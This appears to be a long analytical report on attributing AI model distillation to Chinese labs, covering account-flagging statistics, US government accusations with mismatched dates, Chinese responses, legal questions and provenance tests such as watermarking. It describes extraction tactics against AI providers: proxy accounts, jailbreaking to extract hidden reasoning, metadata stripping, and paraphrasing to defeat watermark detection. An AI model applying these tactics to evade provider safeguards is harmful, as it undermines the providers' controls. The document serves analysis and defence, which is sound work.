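The provider can improve on this by checking whether flagged accounts are connected. Suppose that 80% of the distilling accounts share a payment card with other flagged accounts or send requests in step with them, and that only 1% of the wrongly flagged accounts do. If the provider keeps only the connected accounts, it is left with 792 distilling accounts and about 50 innocent ones, so about 94% of the remaining accounts are distilling.

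| Accounts that remain | Distilling | Not distilling | Share that distil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged accounts | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| Flagged accounts with shared payments or timing | 792 | 50 | 94% |
| The same, if many innocent users buy through transfer stations | 792 | 999 | 44% |

The last row shows a less favourable case. One transfer station may open thousands of accounts with the same few cards and use them to serve students, software firms and AI labs. If 20% of the wrongly flagged accounts, rather than 1%, share payments or timing for that reason, the check leaves 999 innocent accounts beside the 792 distilling ones. Only 44% of the connected accounts are then distilling. The users of the innocent accounts may have broken the provider's regional rules, but they have not distilled anything.

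The connection between the accounts also has to be new information, so matching timing adds nothing if the detector already used it to flag them. Nor are flags on connected accounts necessarily independent evidence. Three accounts that belong to one firm and run the same program could easily trigger the same error together, so the chance of wrongly flagging all three could be much higher than the roughly one in eight million expected if the errors were independent.

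Heavy commercial use can look like distillation, so volume alone is insufficient, and investigators need to compare identities, infrastructure and routes of access.

One anonymous firm may have experienced such an error in November 2026. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a Hacker News post in which a user said Anthropic had accused the firm of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the firm trained no models, and suspected that its automated benchmarks, which ran every time staff changed their AI settings, had triggered the accusation.

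Nobody has confirmed the story. The author did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days after the post. But the mistake is plausible, because a benchmark that repeatedly sends a fixed set of questions resembles an extraction script. The firm would also have struggled to prove its innocence. Even if it showed Anthropic the benchmark, it could not easily prove that it had no hidden model.

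### Who is behind a transfer station?

Even if the provider is certain that a group of accounts is distilling, it still has to identify the customer behind them, which is harder when the accounts belong to a transfer station.

Anthropic reported in September that it had banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and that Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If the same distinctive requests stop in one place and resume in another, the sender is probably the same. But Anthropic found that some accounts in the two pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It therefore could not identify the lab from the pool alone, and must have needed some way to sort the requests within it.

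An analyst may correctly identify one customer of a transfer station and then blame it for the other customers' traffic. For example, a transfer station might pool requests from two fictional labs, Northlake and Redfern, and a Northlake engineer might accidentally send a document with the company's name on it. If the analyst attributed the whole pool to Northlake, the evidence against Northlake would be genuine, but the published total would wrongly include Redfern's requests, and Redfern would escape notice.

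A rival could also easily plant such a document as a false flag, since anyone can put another company's name in a prompt. Imitating a lab's unreleased code over several months would be much harder, so long-running technical work is better evidence than names or email addresses. In its reports, Anthropic suggests that it has both kinds of evidence but does not say how much each contributed to a given attribution.

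### How far intrusion methods carry over

Many methods for attributing intrusions apply to distillation with little change. Analysts can group accounts by their habits and infrastructure, follow an operator who moves after a ban, and wait for someone to make a mistake. Anthropic also numbers its clusters, such as GTG-16005 for Alibaba (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). But each of these labels first appeared in public alongside a company's name, unlike Mandiant's provisional label for the SolarWinds intruders.

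The provider's logs are a clear advantage because an accused lab cannot delete records from Anthropic's computers the way an intruder can from a victim's. The provider can also search months of old traffic for a pattern it has only just recognised.

These logs still have gaps. Some Claude traffic passes through other companies' cloud platforms, and the transfer station holds the records that identify its customers. In a biology case in the same September report, users in unsupported regions hid the content of their requests by using a zero-data-retention service, which is meant not to store the text of requests. A lab with such access could leave a provider with far less to examine.

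The main disadvantage in a distillation case is the lack of malware. Other specialists could find mistakes in Kaspersky's analysis of Olympic Destroyer because they could study the same file. The closest equivalent in a distillation case is the collection of prompts. In a February post, Anthropic published one prompt, which it described as only an approximation of those it had seen. It said it was making "the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contained no IP addresses, account records or server names.

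In September, Anthropic published domain names and an IP address for a network of deceptive dating apps so that other companies could look for the same operators. It also said its attribution of an espionage campaign was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The distillation entries include no comparable indicators and cite no public reporting that readers could compare with Anthropic's findings.

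AI companies have reasons to be cautious about publishing their evidence. The logs contain names, email addresses and company data from people who thought they were using a Chinese model, and publishing their prompts would harm them again. The companies also have to protect their detection methods. But a company could still publish the address of a banned server or explain which indicators it considered strongest.

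### When the accuser is a competitor

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the labs they accuse. Customers may be less willing to switch to Kimi or Qwen if they believe those models are copies, and governments may restrict the models. Mandiant also gained publicity from its report on APT1, but the group it accused, a Chinese army unit, was not a competitor.

Anthropic also has a policy interest. It has consistently supported export controls on advanced chips, and in February it presented distillation as an argument for them. Part of that argument is weak. Anthropic said that large-scale extraction requires access to advanced chips, but computers on the American side generate the model's replies. A lab needs powerful chips mainly to train on those replies or to run its own models.

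An accusation can be true even if the accuser has a conflict of interest, and the companies also have reasons not to exaggerate. They lose revenue if they ban legitimate customers. By claiming that Alibaba conducted 151 million exchanges in three months, Anthropic also admitted an embarrassing weakness in its own defences. It said it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and some of them may be able to spot a mistake.

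The provider competes with the lab it accuses, and this conflict of interest probably affects its definitions more than its raw logs. The provider decides which requests count as distillation, whether to include customer requests that a lab passed on, and when to publish the total. Each choice may be defensible, but the provider has reason to prefer a larger total. The accused lab cannot recalculate the total because it does not have the provider's records.

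The same difficulty affects claims to have reduced distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. If Anthropic based that estimate on the traffic it detected, part of the apparent fall could come from distillers who had learned to avoid detection.

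## What has the US government alleged, and how have the accused replied?

The US government doesn't sell AI models, so it lacks the commercial motive that Anthropic and OpenAI have for accusing Chinese labs, but it does want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Between January 2025 and September 2026, its accusations went from a remark in a television interview to a list of the American models that six Chinese companies had allegedly distilled.

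### From "substantial evidence" to a named model

On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, David Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Sacks was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He did not describe the evidence or say which OpenAI models he meant.

The White House made the issue a matter of policy on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies. He blamed foreign entities "principally based in China", Newsday reported. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he alleged that they extracted capabilities through coordinated proxy accounts and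 jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

Kratsios named no company in the memo, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already accused several. He committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, and neither step required naming companies publicly. Trump's plan to meet Xi Jinping three weeks later, noted by The Next Web, may also have encouraged caution. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry China's AI labs.

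Kratsios was much more specific on 22 July. In a post on X, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He said the United States had information indicating that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, which it had released six days earlier. Because he named both the teacher model and the student model, his accusation is easier to check than anything in Sacks's remark or NSTM-4.

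In the same post, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had probably trained its models on them, according to RYT9's *สหรัฐฯ กล่าวหาบริษัทจีน Moonshot AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยีจาก Anthropic* (2026), a Thai news report. The United States bars the sale of those chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chief executive, who has an interest in selling chips to China, disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

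Both charges could be true, but if Moonshot trained K3 on some of the best chips in the world, less of its performance is left for distillation to explain.

### Did Moonshot have time to distil Fable 5?

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios on X by mocking the timeline. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported the post, which was not a company statement.

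Xian left out Fable 5's first release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model for everyone |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 27 July | The date Moonshot set for publishing K3's weights |

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists Fable 5 as publicly available from 9 to 12 June. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on the 12th and covered all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality. The cutoff would also have stopped transfer stations from reselling the model.

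The two releases were 37 days apart, and Fable 5 was available for about 18 of those days. While the model was offline, Moonshot could also have trained on replies from the first three days.

Eighteen days is long enough to collect a lot of data. Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges with its models between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, there would be about 4.5 million exchanges in 18 days, although nobody has published how many involved Fable 5.

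Xian's joke also assumes that Moonshot would have had to train all of K3 after Fable 5 appeared, but a lab can add distilled data during fine-tuning, in the last few weeks before a release. Outputs from Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3 late in its development. They are unlikely to have been its foundation, because Moonshot had probably settled K3's design and done most of its pretraining before 9 June.

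When Kratsios posted his accusation, outsiders could use K3 but could not examine its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot would publish the weights on 27 July. OpenAI's president said in July that it was too early to judge, even though OpenAI had accused Chinese labs of distillation in February.

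### The September advisory, company by company

The most detailed official accusation so far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. The agencies alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table combines their account with details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

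| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Period | What the data allegedly improved | Supporting detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Twelve, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1 and V3 | Prompts asking models to narrate their reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Eighteen, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Since at least mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3 | The skills it sought, such as software engineering and maths |
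| Alibaba | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Qwen models | The skills it sought, such as customer service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the coding tool Claude Code | Late 2025 | M2 | A switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and prompts telling Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
| StepFun | Nine, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 | Pools of employee accounts that shared the traffic |
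| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning | A total of "billions of tokens" |

The last column describes conduct, in some cases quite specifically, but an outsider could not use these details to confirm who ran the accounts or what happened to the replies. Chen and Li wrote in China's state-run Global Times that the agencies had provided no evidence. More accurately, the agencies described some of what they believe happened but published no records that anyone could check.

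### Do the dates fit?

Outsiders can check whether the listed American models existed when the Chinese companies allegedly used them. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the American models that the agencies say DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 came out later.

| Model on DeepSeek's list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
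| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI model. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out too late to have been used to train DeepSeek's original releases of R1 or V3.

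The agencies may have used the names loosely. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 that August and V3.2 in December, and later American models could have contributed to those versions. But loose naming would not explain the stated period, because a campaign that ended in mid-2025 could not have used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September.

These errors don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, since someone may have combined several campaigns into one list and attached the wrong dates. But the errors matter for the claim about R1, which became famous because DeepSeek seemed to have built a strong model cheaply. The only teachers on the list that were clearly available in time to train R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled, although o1 would have been a more obvious teacher.

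MiniMax's entry has a smaller problem of the same kind. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro could have helped only with a later version such as M2.1. StepFun's dates fit, since all nine models on its list were available by mid-December 2025. Alibaba's entry is too vague to test properly because "Claude Opus" could mean any of several models.

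Moonshot's list has other oddities. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, more than a year before the campaign allegedly began. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open model that anyone can download under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account, so its presence is not evidence of fraud or evasion.

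### How independent is the advisory?

Some of the agencies' material resembles what the companies had already published. For example, Anthropic's February accusation also described MiniMax's 24-hour switch. If the agencies got this detail from Anthropic, their repeating it is not independent evidence.

But the agencies must have had other sources. They accused StepFun, which is not among the seven labs that Anthropic named two days later, and they listed models from Google and xAI. They also described systems that choose routes by price and remove identifying metadata before sending a request. A provider would struggle to see those steps in its own logs. The information might have come from resellers, cloud companies, a former employee or secret intelligence, but readers cannot tell which.

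The agencies' account of Alibaba covers late 2025, while Anthropic's accusations against the company cover April to July 2026. If both are right, Alibaba distilled American models over a long period. But evidence of one campaign does not confirm the details of the other.

### A firm "core" and a hedged "likely"

The agencies wrote that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' model development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and gave no probability or confidence level.

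The amount of data alone can't support the claim, because the same amount can look small or large depending on the stage of training. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 1% of the total. But it fine-tuned V3 on only about 1.5 million examples, and a few million useful exchanges could have replaced all of them.

Sophisticated methods are better evidence that a company values distillation. A company that builds software to switch providers automatically when one blocks it probably expects a substantial benefit. But the company may be wrong about the benefit, or may find distillation worthwhile simply because it is cheap.

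"Core" could also describe distillation's role in the companies' plans or in their models' performance. Budgets, staffing and internal plans might show that distillation was central to a company's strategy, but only the company's own training comparisons could show that it was central to how well its models performed.

In April, Kratsios said the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His argument could eventually provide a rough test of the agencies' claim. If distillation is the core of the accused companies' work, their progress should slow noticeably once providers block most of it. A slowdown could have other causes, such as a chip shortage, but continued fast progress despite effective blocking would count against the claim.

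The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" and, elsewhere, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". CyberScoop's summary said "tacitly encouraged", which is a stronger claim than awareness. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented even awareness as an inference.

Awareness could also mean several things, because the agencies did not say which officials knew, what they knew or when. Chinese officials certainly knew about the accusations by September 2026, because the commerce ministry had responded to them in July. It would be more significant if officials had known about a particular campaign while it was running and could have stopped it.

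Surprisingly, the agencies hedged their claim about what Chinese officials know but not their claim about what the distilled data contributed. Intelligence agencies are well placed to learn what officials know, whereas the main evidence about the data's contribution is inside the Chinese companies. The agencies may have secret evidence that justifies the difference, such as internal documents from the labs, but their published reasoning does not justify it.

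The agencies also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies did not publish their own estimate of the full cost of developing V3.

### How China and the companies replied

China's commerce ministry first responded to the Kimi K3 accusation on 27 July. According to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the American accusations lacked "any actual evidence", had no legal backing and amounted to a double standard. It argued that Washington had ignored the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and the fact that some Chinese models already led the world. It also credited the companies' progress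 to years of basic research.

CSET reads the statement as flatly rejecting the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models, and also arguing that everyone distils. These positions are in tension, although a legal defence might use both. China's Ministry of Commerce did not directly say that Moonshot never trained on Claude's outputs. The ministry's own English version, *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, comes a little closer to a denial because it refers to "fabricated grounds" where CSET's version has "baseless excuses".

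The ministry then made its own accusation, saying it understood that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models in their research and training (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). It named no American company or Chinese model, so its accusation was even less specific than NSTM-4.

Nvidia has indeed built models partly by distilling Chinese ones. But many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that allow this, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly does so, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms generally forbid it. The ministry's comparison is therefore a good answer to anyone who objects to distillation in general, but it doesn't address the complaint about distilling models without permission.

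The ministry also pointed to opposition within the United States. Nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to open Chinese models, and some large companies had defended distillation as a common technique. This is evidence about the harm sanctions could do, not about whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

On 9 September, the day after the agencies published their advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson said they reflected American "technological hegemony" and an attempt to monopolise computing power, Chen and Li reported. The spokesperson again defended distillation as a common, neutral technique and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry did not address the advisory's claims about individual models or mention the dates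 that did not fit.

Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that Washington was forcibly connecting companies' ordinary technical work to the Chinese government and military. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

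People outside the Chinese government also criticized the accusations. Shen reported that several AI experts on X called them "political" and "reckless" after Kratsios's post in July. The experts objected that US officials had offered no justification, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Real innovations would weaken the claim that distillation explains K3's performance, but a lab can invent a better design and still train it on another company's outputs.

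### Is distillation theft?

Kratsios accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". The experts whom Shen quoted replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. American law largely supports them. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also generally give the customer whatever rights the company has in the outputs.

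Providers can also rely on their contracts, so the dispute does not depend on copyright alone. The agencies argue that the Chinese companies broke the providers' terms of use by evading regional restrictions. A lab that opens an account under a false name has accepted those terms, but one that buys access from a transfer station may have no agreement with the provider. The provider might then have to sue the reseller, or argue that the lab induced the reseller to break its contract.

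Critics also point out that American labs trained their own models on other people's work without permission. CyberScoop noted that the companies the agencies want to protect face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations. A company that defends training on millions of unlicensed books will have trouble arguing that training on its chatbot's answers is wrong in itself.

The best reply is that the offence is how the labs obtained the outputs. Kratsios called legitimate distillation a vital part of open innovation, but objected to Moonshot doing it covertly. The agencies also accepted that distillation is a useful research technique, but described fraudulent accounts, stripped metadata and prompts designed to extract hidden reasoning.

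A federal judge drew this kind of distinction in a case against Anthropic in June 2025, ruling that training Claude on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books. By similar reasoning, a lab could be free to train on a model's outputs and still be liable for lying to get them.

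However, evasion alone does not show that someone was distilling, since professors and hobbyists also use the grey market, as Lawfare reported.

Just Security also argues that a distilled model may not inherit the original's safety guardrails. If its developer then publishes the weights, anyone could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons development. This concern is serious, but it applies to any capable open model without good safeguards, including one that a lab trained entirely on its own data. It is therefore more a reason for governments to care about the result than an argument that the lab stole something.

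### From accusations to penalties

American officials have raised the possibility of penalties several times. Members of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, eight days before NSTM-4. After Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned on X that Chinese companies could face sanctions over covert distillation. The Next Web described the September advisory as the kind of document governments issue shortly before they discuss sanctions. The advisory makes recommendations for American companies but does not penalize Chinese ones.

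One of the six companies, Zhipu (Z.AI), had already been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, which limits the American technology it can buy. The department listed Zhipu because, it said, the company's AI research had helped to modernise China's military. The listing therefore does not support the later accusation that Zhipu distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude.

The agencies also advised providers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning. Providers can do this without waiting for a court or a sanctions decision. SecureWorld reported that providers are supposed to tell safety researchers about such changes but not the suspects, who could otherwise find a way around them.

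This could make distilled data less useful while avoiding the public damage of a false accusation. But it also removes the main way to discover a mistake. A customer whose account Anthropic bans knows about the ban and can appeal, but a company that runs a large set of automated benchmarks might get worse answers for months and conclude that the model was bad.

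## Can tests on a finished model show which model it learned from?

A provider's account records end when a reply leaves its servers, so they cannot show whether anyone trained on it. The finished model may contain evidence of such training, and anyone who can query the model or download its weights can look for it without the provider's logs or the accused lab's cooperation. Researchers have built several provenance tests. Some work almost perfectly in small experiments, where conditions are much easier than in a real dispute.

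### When a model calls itself Claude

In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described this as a signal that Moonshot had trained the model on data from Anthropic. The behavior is some evidence that the training data included text in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, but it does not show how the text got there. People post their conversations with Claude online, and a developer who gathers web pages for pretraining will collect some of them. Developers also share and sell datasets of model-written answers, and a lab may use one without knowing which model wrote the answers.

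A lab that distils Claude on purpose can easily keep its model from calling itself Claude by replacing "Claude" with its own model's name in the data before training. It can also stop the name from appearing in the data at all, as MiniMax allegedly did by telling Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Whether a model calls itself Claude may therefore depend more on how carefully its developer cleaned the data than on how the developer got it.

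Shared stock phrases are even weaker evidence. AI models in general seem to often use the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly", according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Overall resemblance can mislead too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its genuine derivative. A tester who finds a resemblance therefore needs to know how closely unrelated models resemble each other.

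A more distinctive quirk is that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, according to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred o1's text with those characters to the same text with the characters replaced by plain codes. Four models trained on o1's outputs scored between 0.057 and 0.073, while nine models with no expected link to o1 scored at most 0.037. The researchers still consider this a cue, not standalone evidence.

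### Distillation inference

Researchers can learn how unrelated models behave by training some. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) did this in five steps.

1. The auditor takes questions that the accused lab is believed to have sent to the teacher, and collects the teacher's reasoning on each one.
2. The auditor trains two groups of comparison models from the same starting model. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning, and the other learns only from reference answers.
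3. The auditor measures how well every comparison model, and the suspect, predicts the teacher's reasoning token by token.
4. For each question, the auditor calculates how much better the suspect's score fits the first group than the second, and adds up the results.
5. The auditor compares the suspect's total with the totals of the models that never saw the teacher's reasoning.

The last step produces a p-value, which estimates how often an independent model would match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. If k of M independent models score at least as high as the suspect, then p = (1 + k) / (M + 1). Chen and Du trained 50 models in each group, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 0.02.

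The teacher was a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the suspects were versions of Meta's Llama with 3 billion. On a single question, a distilled model outscored an independent one only about two times in three, where chance would give one in two. Over 500 questions, the two groups' scores did not overlap, and at a significance level of 0.02 the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. One version of the test uses only the suspect's generated text, so an auditor could use it on a model whose weights are secret.

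Chen and Du also trained suspect models on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. These models' scores fell, and fell further when a different model wrote the paraphrases. The test still flagged them all at a looser threshold of 0.05, but their scores lay in the gap between the two groups. Training new comparison models on paraphrased text made the result clear again, but an auditor would have to guess that the lab had paraphrased the reasoning.

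The method assumes that the accused lab's training data included the questions, and that the lab trained its model the same way the auditor trained the comparison models. Neither is easy to establish. An innocent lab might train its model on reasoning from its own older models or from an open model. Neither group of comparison models represents that case, so the 2% error rate may not apply to it.

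### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Chen and Du's auditor relies on the provider's logs to choose the questions. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* avoids the need for logs by comparing the suspect model with an earlier version. The tester puts public questions to several candidate teacher models and measures how much more predictable each teacher's answers are to the later version than to the earlier one. If the developer trained the later version on Claude's outputs, Claude's answers should show the largest gain in predictability.

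The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students the researchers trained. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from R1. In one experiment with a small student, it ranked the right teacher first after only 32 training examples. A match may therefore be good evidence that a lab trained on a teacher's outputs, but almost no evidence that those outputs made the model much better.

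Deciding whether any of the candidates taught the model is harder. The tester has to choose how far ahead of the runner-up the top candidate must be to be accused. The researchers checked for false accusations by removing the true teacher from the list, so the right answer was "none of these". When they set the threshold using students of the same teachers, there were no false accusations in 19 cases. When they set it without any students of the true teacher, there were 5. An investigator facing a new American model would be closer to the second situation.

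The method failed completely when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning, so outsiders cannot properly test for the teachers that matter most in this dispute. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the comparison, testing whether the suspect's outputs are more predictable to the teacher than unrelated models' outputs are. This test needs only text from the suspect, but from the teacher it needs internal scores, which a closed provider may not share.

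The researchers also did not test students that learned from several teachers. They do not know which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them. This is a serious limitation because the September 2026 advisory lists 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled.

The researchers tried their method on some disputed models. For R1, the candidates near the top included a preview version of Alibaba's QwQ, and also o1, which the advisory had left off its list of R1's alleged teachers. But for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open model, the method ranked R1 and QwQ highest. Taken at face value, this would mean that OpenAI had distilled a Chinese model. The researchers suggest that all these models may have inherited something from o1. They also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older model.

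They describe these findings as preliminary. One researcher works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so an independent repeat of the R1 test would be useful. Their published code makes that easier.

### One false alarm in fifty

A p-value of 0.02 means that about 2% of innocent models would match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does, not that the suspect has a 2% chance of being innocent. Someone who tests 50 innocent models at that level will get one false alarm on average. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

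As with flagged accounts, the probability that a match is correct depends on how many of the tested models learned from the suspected source. If only one of 51 models learned from Claude, a test that catches it will flag about two models, one of them wrongly.

An accuser who tests 50 models and announces only the match has therefore left out an important fact, the number of models tested. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 50 innocent models at about 5%, the tester would need a threshold of 0.001 for each model. With distillation inference, that would require at least 999 comparison models that had not been trained on the teacher's reasoning. Training that many models the size of a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive.

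### Secret keys and decoys

A provider can get the same precision with much less effort if it has marked its outputs in advance. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and uses a random number to choose among them. To create a watermark, the provider replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence.

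A student that trains on marked text can pick up a faint trace of the watermark. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta developed a test for this trace in *Watermark Basins* (2026). The tester has the teacher answer 512 questions under the real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used for customers. For each batch of answers, and for the suspect's answers, the tester calculates how the weights of a small, fixed model would have to change to make that text more likely.

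Most of each change comes from the subject and writing style, which all the batches share. The tester removes the part that text from unrelated models also produces, then ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely the remainder matches the suspect's. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000, so a real key in first place gives 0.001. A model that never learned from the marked text is no more likely to match the real key than a decoy, even if it sounds just like the teacher.

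Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each watermark setting, using 24 starting models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The table shows the share of students the test detected.

| False-positive rate | Watermark based on one preceding token | Watermark based on three preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 80% |
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 45% |

At the strictest rate, the best earlier method that uses only a suspect's text detected 29% and 1.3%. Most of the students the new test missed had also failed to learn the task. Preparing the keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, but analysing each suspect's answers then took less than two hours.

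Rewriting the teacher's reasoning is a much bigger problem. After a mild paraphrase, the test still detected 90 to 100% of students at a 5% false-positive rate. After a moderate one, it detected only 5 to 33%, depending on the watermark. The rewriting did not make the students any worse at maths, so a lab that suspected a watermark could remove most of the evidence without losing much performance.

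Mixing data also weakens the trace, so a negative result is poor evidence of innocence. With the three-token watermark and a 1% false-positive rate, the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples were marked, but its detection rate exceeded 90% once three-quarters were. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning examples also reduced detection to about chance, although reinforcement learning barely affected it. When students had learned maths from the teacher, a test that used ordinary chat questions found almost nothing.

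A positive result also needs care. The false-positive rate matches the nominal rate on average across many possible keys, but a provider may use one key against every suspect. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of samples from unrelated models, while the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged up to 26%, about twice what chance would explain. Before accusing anyone, a provider should test its key on models it knows were not trained on its outputs. It should also commit to the key in advance, because a dishonest tester could otherwise try many keys and claim afterwards that the one with the strongest result was the real key. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), which proposes another way for a provider to mark its outputs, also uses p-values to limit false accusations.

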